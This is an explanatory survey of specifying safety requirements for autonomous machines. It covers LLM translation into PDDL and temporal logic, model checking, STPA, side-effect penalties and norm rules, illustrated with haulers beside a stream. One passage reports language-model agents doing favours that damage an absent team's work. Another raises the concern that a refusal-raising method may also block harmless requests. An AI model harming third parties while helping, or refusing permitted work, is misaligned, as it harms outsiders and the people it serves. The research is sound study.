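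Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether language models could translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for listing the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A conventional planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The benchmark contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct translations from three simple settings: a robotic hand stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls between rooms, and robots painting floor tiles.

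The same problem can be written correctly in many ways, so Zuo and colleagues couldn't check a translation just by comparing its text with a correct version. For example, "hauler 1 is at the tip" and "hauler 1 is at the tip and not at the loader" describe the same goal if a hauler can be in only one place. Their program therefore adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then represents the translation and the correct version as networks of objects and facts, and checks whether the objects can be paired so that the networks match.

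GPT-4o, tested without examples or additional training, produced PDDL that a program could read in 96.1 per cent of cases. A planner could solve 94.4 per cent of the problems, but only 24.8 per cent matched the text description. About 70 in every 100 outputs would therefore have led to a valid plan for the wrong problem. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, achieved the 34.2 per cent after the researchers had trained it further on examples from the benchmark. They also tested two smaller Gemma 2 models and OpenAI's o1-mini.

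The figures are weak evidence of how well current models translate safety requirements. All five models date from 2024, and the 24.8 and 34.2 per cent are the scores of two particular models, so other models could score outside that range. The task was also to describe a planning problem, not to state what an agent must never do. Many of the errors had little to do with misunderstanding the text. The models often declared types of object, such as "block" or "room", although the version of PDDL in the test had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations.

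A more recent paper, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), describes a system in which GPT-5.4 uses PDDL to solve planning problems. The system solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90 per cent in the fourth, which would be unlikely if three out of four translations were wrong. But this is only indirect evidence that the translations are correct, because a translation may omit a restriction that the resulting plan happens to satisfy.

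Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, looked at this difference directly. In their system, a language model writes a PDDL problem, several programs check it, and a second language model call compares it with the original text. If any check fails, the first model receives a list of faults and tries again, for up to three attempts in total. The researchers then compared the accepted problems with reference versions that the system had not seen.

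The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, with additional runs on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In all of them, the system often accepted problems that did not match the reference, especially those involving time or quantities. A mismatch isn't always an error, because for many problems the researchers could compare only the listed facts, not the full meaning. Still, the results suggest that even with newer models, passing the automatic checks is weak evidence of a faithful translation.

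For temporal logic, *LTLGuard* (2026) reports tests of small language models that an organisation could run on its own computers. Its system makes a model follow the grammar of the logic and shows it relevant examples. The table compares two of these models with GPT-4o's result on the planning task.

| Model | Translates into | Well-formed | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | PDDL | 96.1% | 24.8% |
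| Mistral-7B, alone | Temporal logic | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B with LTLGuard | Temporal logic | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, alone | Temporal logic | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B with LTLGuard | Temporal logic | 92.8% | 67.1% |

LTLGuard made both Mistral models equally good at producing well-formed formulas, but their accuracy still differed greatly. Even with the better model, more than a quarter of the well-formed formulas had the wrong meaning.

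Newcomb and Ochoa tested larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They had each of six models translate every requirement five times and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming useful assistants for engineers who formalise requirements, without special training for the task. But 15 requirements are too few to show how often a model would misread the rules of a building site, and the researchers envisage a process that is only partly automatic.

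### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

A program that checks grammar can't detect a wrong meaning, because the wrong formula is usually a correct formula for some other requirement. Take the sentence "whenever a person is in the lane, the hauler stops". Let *p* now mean "a person is in the lane" and *s* "the hauler is standing still". A language model or a tired engineer might write any of these:

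| Formula | What it requires | A run that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| □ (*p* → ◇ *s*) | After a person is in the lane, the hauler stops at some time | The hauler runs her over and stops at the tip |
| (□ *p*) → *s* | If a person is in the lane at every moment, the hauler is standing still at the start | The lane is empty for one second, and the hauler does as it likes for the rest of the day |
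| □ (*p* → *s*) | The hauler is standing still at every moment when a person is in the lane | The hauler is already standing still when she enters |

The last formula is closest in meaning to the sentence, but a moving hauler can't stop the moment somebody enters. The site manager probably meant that the hauler should stop before it reaches the person, so the formula needs to include distances and speeds. A model checker would accept all three formulas and might report that the group satisfies the first two. Dantas and colleagues call this result false assurance, because the verification is correct but doesn't address the danger.

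Requirements for groups offer further opportunities for mistakes. "The haulers can keep the lane safe" might mean that they can do so together, or that either can do so alone. In the notation for strategies, the two readings are

⟨⟨*h*₁, *h*₂⟩⟩ □ *ok* and ⟨⟨*h*₁⟩⟩ □ *ok* ∧ ⟨⟨*h*₂⟩⟩ □ *ok*

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the haulers. If one hauler breaks down, the difference matters a great deal. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) examines translations of this kind. The researchers rejected a purely mathematical test of whether two formulas mean the same, partly because a correct translation may use different names for the agents and facts. They had a language model judge whether a formula preserved the intended team, strategy and timing. This makes marking easier, but the judge may misread a sentence in the same way as the translator.

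### Checking the meaning

If a correct formula already exists, a program can test whether the new one is equivalent to it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) scores translations with such a test, and also tests whether a formula is satisfiable (some run satisfies it) and non-trivial (some run violates it). A formula that fails either of these last two tests is almost certainly a mistake. Engineers can use them on real projects, where there is no correct formula to compare with, but they catch only crude errors. For example, the rule that a hauler with a muddy camera satisfies would pass both, because a hauler with a working camera can break it.

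Another method is to translate the same sentence several times and see whether the results agree. Newcomb and Ochoa measure this by the share of matching pairs. If only four of five formulas are the same, six of the ten pairs match and the score is 0.6. Disagreement is a useful warning that the sentence may be ambiguous, but agreement is less informative because a model may make the same mistake five times.

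Newcomb and Ochoa also use pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* translations is correct. If three of a model's five formulas are right, pass@1 is 60 per cent and pass@3 is 100 per cent, because any three of the five must include a correct one. A high pass@3 helps an engineer only if somebody can tell which formulas are correct.

People who don't know temporal logic therefore need another way to judge a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence. They also recommend ltl2timeline, a program that draws a formula as a timeline. An earlier tool, NL2Spec, breaks a sentence into fragments and shows the translation of each, so the user can correct one fragment without rewriting the whole formula. When a model explains a formula it wrote, it may describe what the sentence means instead of what the formula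 means. A timeline avoids this problem if a program computes it from the formula alone.

Engineers can also test a formula on short traces for which everybody knows the right verdict. For the rule about the lane, the hauler might stop well short of the surveyor in one trace, run her over and then stop at the tip in another, and have a camera that has failed in a third. If the formula accepts the second trace, it is wrong. The surveyor can help choose these traces without reading the formula, and she probably knows of situations in the lane that the engineers have never seen.

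## Requirements that are missing, in conflict or disputed

Even if engineers translated every written requirement correctly into a formula, the haulers could still cover a neighbour's washing in dust, because nobody wrote a requirement about dust. Correct formulas also don't determine what a machine should do when two requirements conflict, or resolve disagreements between the people who wrote the requirements.

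### Where harm to the stream begins and ends

"Nothing pollutes the stream" is harder to specify than "nobody is injured", because an injury happens to one person at one moment, whereas pollution has no obvious boundary in place, time or cause. Diesel that drips onto the track may enter the stream through a drain 200 metres away. Soil that the haulers loosen in July may wash into the water in November, when the machines are working somewhere else. Fish in a pond downstream may be killed by diesel from the site combined with fertiliser from a farm, when neither would have killed them alone.

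Small discharges can also add up. Suppose the stream can absorb 50 millilitres of diesel a day without harm, and each machine's specification allows it to lose up to 20. Two machines together lose at most 40, which is harmless, but all three may lose 60. The group then violates the requirement even though each machine meets its specification, as with the haulers in the lane.

An engineer could write a limit for the group:

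□ (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *b* ≤ 50)

where *q*₁ to *q*₃ are the millilitres that each machine has lost into the stream in the past 24 hours, and *b* is what everybody else has released. The formula is precise, but it depends on choices that the requirement leaves open. If the flow halves in a dry week, the limit should probably halve too. If a farm upstream releases 40 millilitres, even one machine may be too many. And if one millilitre a day stays in the mud, the stream bed will contain a quarter of a litre after 250 working days, even if no 24-hour total ever exceeded the limit. The machines also have no way to measure *b* without a sensor in the water.

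Research on the safety of autonomous machines offers little help here. In *Environment-Centric Safety Requirements for Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 papers from 2009 to 2019 on drones and other robots. They divided requirements into two groups. Hazard elimination concerns a machine's own faults. The machine should either tolerate a fault and carry on or fail in a way that does little harm. Conflict avoidance concerns other machines, people, and constraints such as obstacles, regulations and protected zones. For each type of requirement, they judged how mature the methods were for monitoring, analysing data, planning a response and carrying it out.

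Some combinations had no research. Proactive monitoring, which looks for trouble before it happens, had received less attention than monitoring that reacts to it. Luo and colleagues also call for more work on machines that share a space without interfering with each other.

Their classification has no category for ecological harm, although the paper mentions it in a list of possible losses. There, "environment" means a machine's surroundings, including people and other machines. The protected zones come closest to covering ecological harm, and the review warns that a drone without the latest no-fly zones could seriously affect them. But a hauler can pollute a protected zone without entering it, because spilled diesel can flow downhill into the zone.

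More recently, Farrell and colleagues included sustainability among the qualities that autonomous systems need beyond the nine in ISO/IEC 25010, a standard for software quality. Such systems should not "overly burden" the environment with pollution or energy use. Engineers would then have to consider environmental harm, but somebody still has to decide how much pollution or energy use is too much.

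### Working backwards from accidents

Engineers can search for missing requirements by starting with the accidents they want to prevent and working backwards to the commands that could cause them. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this purpose. She holds that a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe, so engineers using STPA look for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts.

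The analysts first list the accidents and the hazards that could lead to them. For the stream, the accident might be diesel polluting the water, and a hazard might be a leaking machine standing where its diesel can drain into the stream. They turn each hazard into a constraint, here that no leaking machine stands there. They then draw a control structure showing every controller, the commands it can give, the equipment that carries them out and the sensors that report back.

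Next, they ask whether each command could be dangerous in any of four ways. The table shows this step for "stop", a command the site's controller can send to a hauler.

| What the controller does | Example of a dangerous case |
|---|---|
| Gives the command | It stops a leaking hauler beside the stream |
| Does not give the command | It lets a leaking hauler set off towards the stream |
| Gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It stops the hauler only after the leak has reached a drain |
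| Ends it too soon or maintains it too long | It lets the hauler restart before anybody has repaired the leak |

Each dangerous case is an "unsafe control action" and leads to a new constraint. From the first row, the analysts might conclude that the controller must send a leaking hauler to the paved yard if it can still get there. Finally, they look for causes. For example, the controller might lack information about the leak or have an outdated position for the hauler.

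Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, used STPA on two vehicles that their university, KTH in Stockholm, was preparing for a competition. The vehicles had to communicate with those of other teams to merge two convoys and cross a T-junction. The car industry's standard methods were designed for one vehicle at a time, and the other vehicles in a convoy may come from different makers.

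The analysts defined three accidents: a collision with another vehicle, a collision with the surroundings, and acceleration too strong for the driver. From these they derived seven hazards. They identified nine control loops and found 98 unsafe control actions in two workshops. In one such action, the supervisory controller switches on the cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. The car then has no target for adjusting its speed and may come too close to the vehicles around it. One possible cause is that the radio link and the car's own perception fail at the same time, leaving the car without reports from the other vehicles or a correct estimate of their positions.

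The analysis led the team to change its design during the work and to recommend a way to detect when the wheels lose grip. It was less useful for setting priorities, because nearly all the resulting constraints received the highest integrity level in ISO 26262.

Oscarsson and colleagues are most critical of the search for causes, which they describe as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of any more. Its completeness therefore depended on the expertise and imagination of the four to six participants. The first step of STPA, listing the accidents to consider, has a similar weakness. STPA can produce 98 detailed findings from a short list of accidents, but none will concern pollution if nobody listed it.

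### Regret and surprise

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, want engineers to look for situations in which an agent does its job and still causes harm. In their example, an agent that monitors patients detects a rare but harmless heart rhythm, mistakes it for cardiac arrest and gives the patient an electric shock. The agent responds as it was built to respond to cardiac arrest, but without checking whether calling a nurse would be safer.

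Engineers collect such cases in workshops. For each one, they record the circumstances, what the agent did, what happened, what else it could have done and how that would have turned out. They then set thresholds for when the agent may carry on and when it has to involve a person.

The running system uses two signals. The first is surprise, which is 1 if an observation differs from every outcome the engineers anticipated by more than a set margin, and otherwise 0. The second is a regret index:

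*D* = min(1, *P* × *S* / *T*)

*P* grows with the number *n* of times the agent has recently prompted the user, normally as 0.1 × e^(0.15*n*). *S* measures how slowly the user responds and how often they refuse or give up. *T* is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as regret accumulates. If *D* is below 0.6, the agent carries on, though more cautiously if something unexpected has happened. At 0.6 or above, it interrupts its task or switches to a fail-safe mode, and from a second, higher threshold it hands over to a person.

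For example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5. Together with a few refusals, this delay makes *S* = 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with *T* at 0.8, *D* is about 0.27. After five, with *T* at 0.6, *D* is about 0.56, just short of the threshold.

The researchers simulated 100 runs of 100 steps each. When the sensors froze and gave no sign of trouble, 96 per cent of the runs that relied on surprise alone ended in a silent failure, but none of the runs that also used the regret index did. The index triggered an intervention after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 steps for surprise alone. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 made the system unsafe.

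The comparison favours the index, since a method that depends on sensors is bound to do badly when the sensors freeze. The data were also all synthetic. Almohammadi and colleagues therefore applied the index to recordings of language models responding to 208 harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark. Refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 175 to 189, and GPT-OSS-120B's refusal rate rose from 95.5 to 100 per cent. Five other models, which had refused fewer than 7 per cent of the requests, hardly changed. They conclude that the method can strengthen a model's safety training but can't replace it.

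Even the gains are hard to interpret. In this test, *S* depended on a severity score for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright, so the index already contained information about what was wrong with the request. All 208 requests were harmful, so the test couldn't measure how many harmless requests the method would have blocked.

For missing requirements, the more promising step comes after repeated surprises, when engineers return to their model and add the obstacle they had overlooked. But only something the system observes can count as a surprise. The regret index is even less useful for the stream, because it depends on how people respond to prompts and gets no responses from fish.

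### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Designers can discourage an agent from changing more than its task requires, instead of trying to list every harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 2016 and 2017 that proposed penalties for large or irreversible changes. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making desirable states harder to reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this in 2020 as attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could perform other tasks.

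Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent also has *N* auxiliary tasks, which it is not trying to carry out. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well it could do on task *i* from then on if it took action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. In a simple version, the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The sum adds up the changes over all the auxiliary tasks, and λ sets how heavily they count.

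A hauler might be able to take either a short cut through the stream, with a reward of 10, or the track, with a reward of 8. Its auxiliary tasks are to reach the gate and to fetch a bucket of clean water. If it does nothing, it could score 5 on the first and 9 on the second. After the short cut, the scores would be 6 and 1, an average change of 4.5 from doing nothing. After the track, they would be 6 and 9, an average change of 0.5. With λ = 1, the short cut is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and the track 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the hauler takes the track although no rule mentions the stream. With λ = 0.1, it would take the short cut.

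The method relies on the hope that an action with large effects on many auxiliary tasks will also have large effects on what people care about. If none of the tasks had involved water, the penalty would not have protected the stream. A designer also has to choose λ. The 2026 paper addresses this by adjusting the penalty's strength during use, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. It also allows actions to be scored without the *Q* values.

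The result also depends on what the agent compares its action with. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains why the starting state is a poor choice. If rain has muddied the water since the morning, the hauler would be penalised for the rain. The paper compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as the formula above does, so the agent gets no penalty for standing still and no repeated penalties for one action. The formula also penalises a machine for cleaning up the stream, but the paper's penalty covers only negative effects, so the agent needs some way of telling which effects are negative.

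### Sharing a penalty between machines

When several agents cause a side effect together, comparing each agent's action with doing nothing can penalise the harm too little or too often. In the example of the three machines, each loses 20 millilitres of diesel into a stream that can absorb 50. If each machine's software calculates the effect as though the others were standing still, the total is a harmless 20 millilitres and no machine is penalised. If it assumes that the others carry on, the total is 60 millilitres with the machine's own diesel and a harmless 40 without it, so each machine receives the full penalty and the group is penalised three times for one harm.

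Adding a fourth machine makes the second method fail in the opposite direction. The total is now 80 millilitres, and removing any one machine would still leave 60. No machine makes a difference by itself, so none receives a penalty, although the pollution is worse than before.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with robots that cause little or no harm separately but do cause it together, such as warehouse robots carrying boxes of different sizes. The group first receives a joint penalty. A program then estimates each robot's share of the blame by calculating what would have happened if that robot had acted differently, and divides the penalty accordingly. This avoids giving every robot the full penalty or giving them all none. But the method needs a joint penalty to start with, so somebody must already have recognised the combined effect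 as harmful.

Language-model agents can harm outsiders by helping each other. In the experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for another team, some of which would damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the share of these favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. However, the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 instead of 77.5 per cent, and the agents that had asked for help succeeded less often.

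The researchers also used an automatic check to give agents feedback on which earlier changes had caused later errors. Their results suggest that with this feedback, agents can keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do so. On the building site, a downstream sensor could provide similar feedback if engineers could trace a rise in diesel to a particular machine. This would help the hauler more than discouraging it from moving in general.

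### Rules with exceptions

Other researchers try to write down more of what people expect. SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. They specify how a system should respond to particular circumstances, and each can have exceptions. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate them with a robot that assists a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

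- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, *unless* the person does not agree, in which case do not call within four minutes.

The people involved derive the second rule from a principle, respect for the person's autonomy. They choose something observable to stand for it, the person's agreement, and connect that to an ability of the robot, such as recognising speech.

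The two rules can conflict. If the person falls and refuses help at noon, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the first rule requires a call by 12:03 and the second forbids one until 12:04. A model checker can find such conflicts by comparing the rules in pairs. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which would leave the robot at least a minute to call, however soon the alarm sounds after the refusal.

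That resolves the contradiction, but a refusal then counts for only one minute even when there is no smoke. An explicit exception for fire would protect the person's wishes better. A model checker would accept either version, so people have to choose between them.

Another program checks the whole set of rules against lists of what the robot must prevent and what it must still be able to do. It found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because the rules banned calling without the person's agreement. The revised rule applies the ban only to people who respond, so the robot must now be able to check for a response, for example by asking "Are you okay?" The program can also detect rules that fail to prevent a harm, but only if someone has listed that harm.

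Exceptions to a rule can have their own exceptions. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. Treating "unless" as "or" leads to logical inconsistencies when a rule has more than one exception, so the paper nests each exception inside the previous one. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates such rules into classical logic, so that a program can check their consistency and work out what the robot must do. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) is about enforcing them while the system is running.

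### Choosing between people affected differently

On the building site, mud on the cameras endangers the surveyor, but washing it off sends dirty water into the stream. The surveyor would like frequent washing, and an angler downstream would like none. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends involving a range of stakeholders because they may disagree about what is sufficiently safe. It also suggests using simulation to show them the behaviour the requirements describe. A simulation could show the surveyor and the angler the effects of each washing schedule, but they might still disagree.

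*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed. It calls disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and recommends looking for acceptable ways to manage it, such as procedures modelled on voting.

A vote does not always produce a winner. The site could wash the cameras every hour, wash them once a day and drive slowly, or close the track along the stream and move the work into a meadow. The table shows how three people might rank these options.

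| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Wash hourly | Drive slowly | Close the track |
| Angler | Drive slowly | Close the track | Wash hourly |
| Surveyor | Close the track | Wash hourly | Drive slowly |

Two of the three prefer hourly washing to slow driving, two prefer slow driving to closing the track, and two prefer closing the track to hourly washing. Whichever option the site adopts, a majority prefers another. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century. A vote also gives equal say to the manager, who risks a delay, and the surveyor, who risks her life.

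It also matters who takes part in setting the requirements. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient withdraws consent to full monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors, respecting their wishes means stopping, but doing its job means continuing. The system's engineer considered stopping unacceptable because switching off the sensors would compromise the system.

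The engineer and two experts on requirements negotiated a solution in which the system would anonymise the data and change how it transmits them, and the requirement restricting outdoor tracking would be dropped. This may be a reasonable compromise, but no patient took part in the negotiation, although the method calls for participants without a technical background. The session was only a preliminary test, but it shows how easily the people who understand a system can bargain away a requirement that protects somebody else. On the site, the angler is the person most likely to be absent from such a negotiation.

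### Fixed in advance or revised in use

Calinescu and colleagues want people to settle the rules before a system goes into service. Engineers must specify the system's abilities, collect the rules, check them for conflicts, build them in and verify that the system follows them. If any stage fails, for example because the people concerned can't agree, the system should not go into service, and they consider cancelling it a good outcome. Almohammadi and colleagues also favour thresholds set in advance, because an agent that works out its own limits as it goes may call for help only after it has done something irreversible. Engineers can also verify fixed rules, and people know what they have agreed to.

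But people often understand a requirement only after experiencing its effects. The surveyor might agree in advance to haulers passing six metres away, then find it unbearable within days. Silva Junior and colleagues note that the implications of a value may emerge only after a system is in use. Song and colleagues point out that even one person's preferences change over time and may contradict each other, so they call for systems that can adapt.

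Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to new norms during use as an open problem. They keep the rules separate from the robot's main software so that engineers can update the rules without retraining the software. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish hard ethics, such as safety, which is not negotiable, from soft ethics, such as privacy and fairness, which can be traded off depending on the context. On this view, a site can revise its washing schedule but not the requirement that nobody is injured.

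The distinction helps, but a badly written safety rule must still be open to revision. The care robot's original rule would have left an unconscious person on the floor. Somebody must be able to correct such a rule after the robot is in use, although the change requires new verification.

For smaller changes, engineers can verify a range instead of a single value. Before work begins, they might prove that the site meets all its requirements if the haulers start braking between 15 and 25 metres from a person. The surveyor could then choose 20 metres after a bad week without a new proof. A stricter setting outside that range may be unsafe, because haulers that start braking at 40 metres might stop so often that they block the track for an ambulance.

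Changing a rule can also create a conflict if the machines in a group receive the change at different times. Suppose the manager changes the rule for the narrow lane to give priority to the empty hauler instead of the loaded one. Either rule works if both haulers follow it. But if the empty hauler receives the update at ten o'clock and the loaded one at five past, for five minutes each will follow a rule that gives it priority. The controller should therefore hold both machines outside the lane until both have confirmed the new rule.
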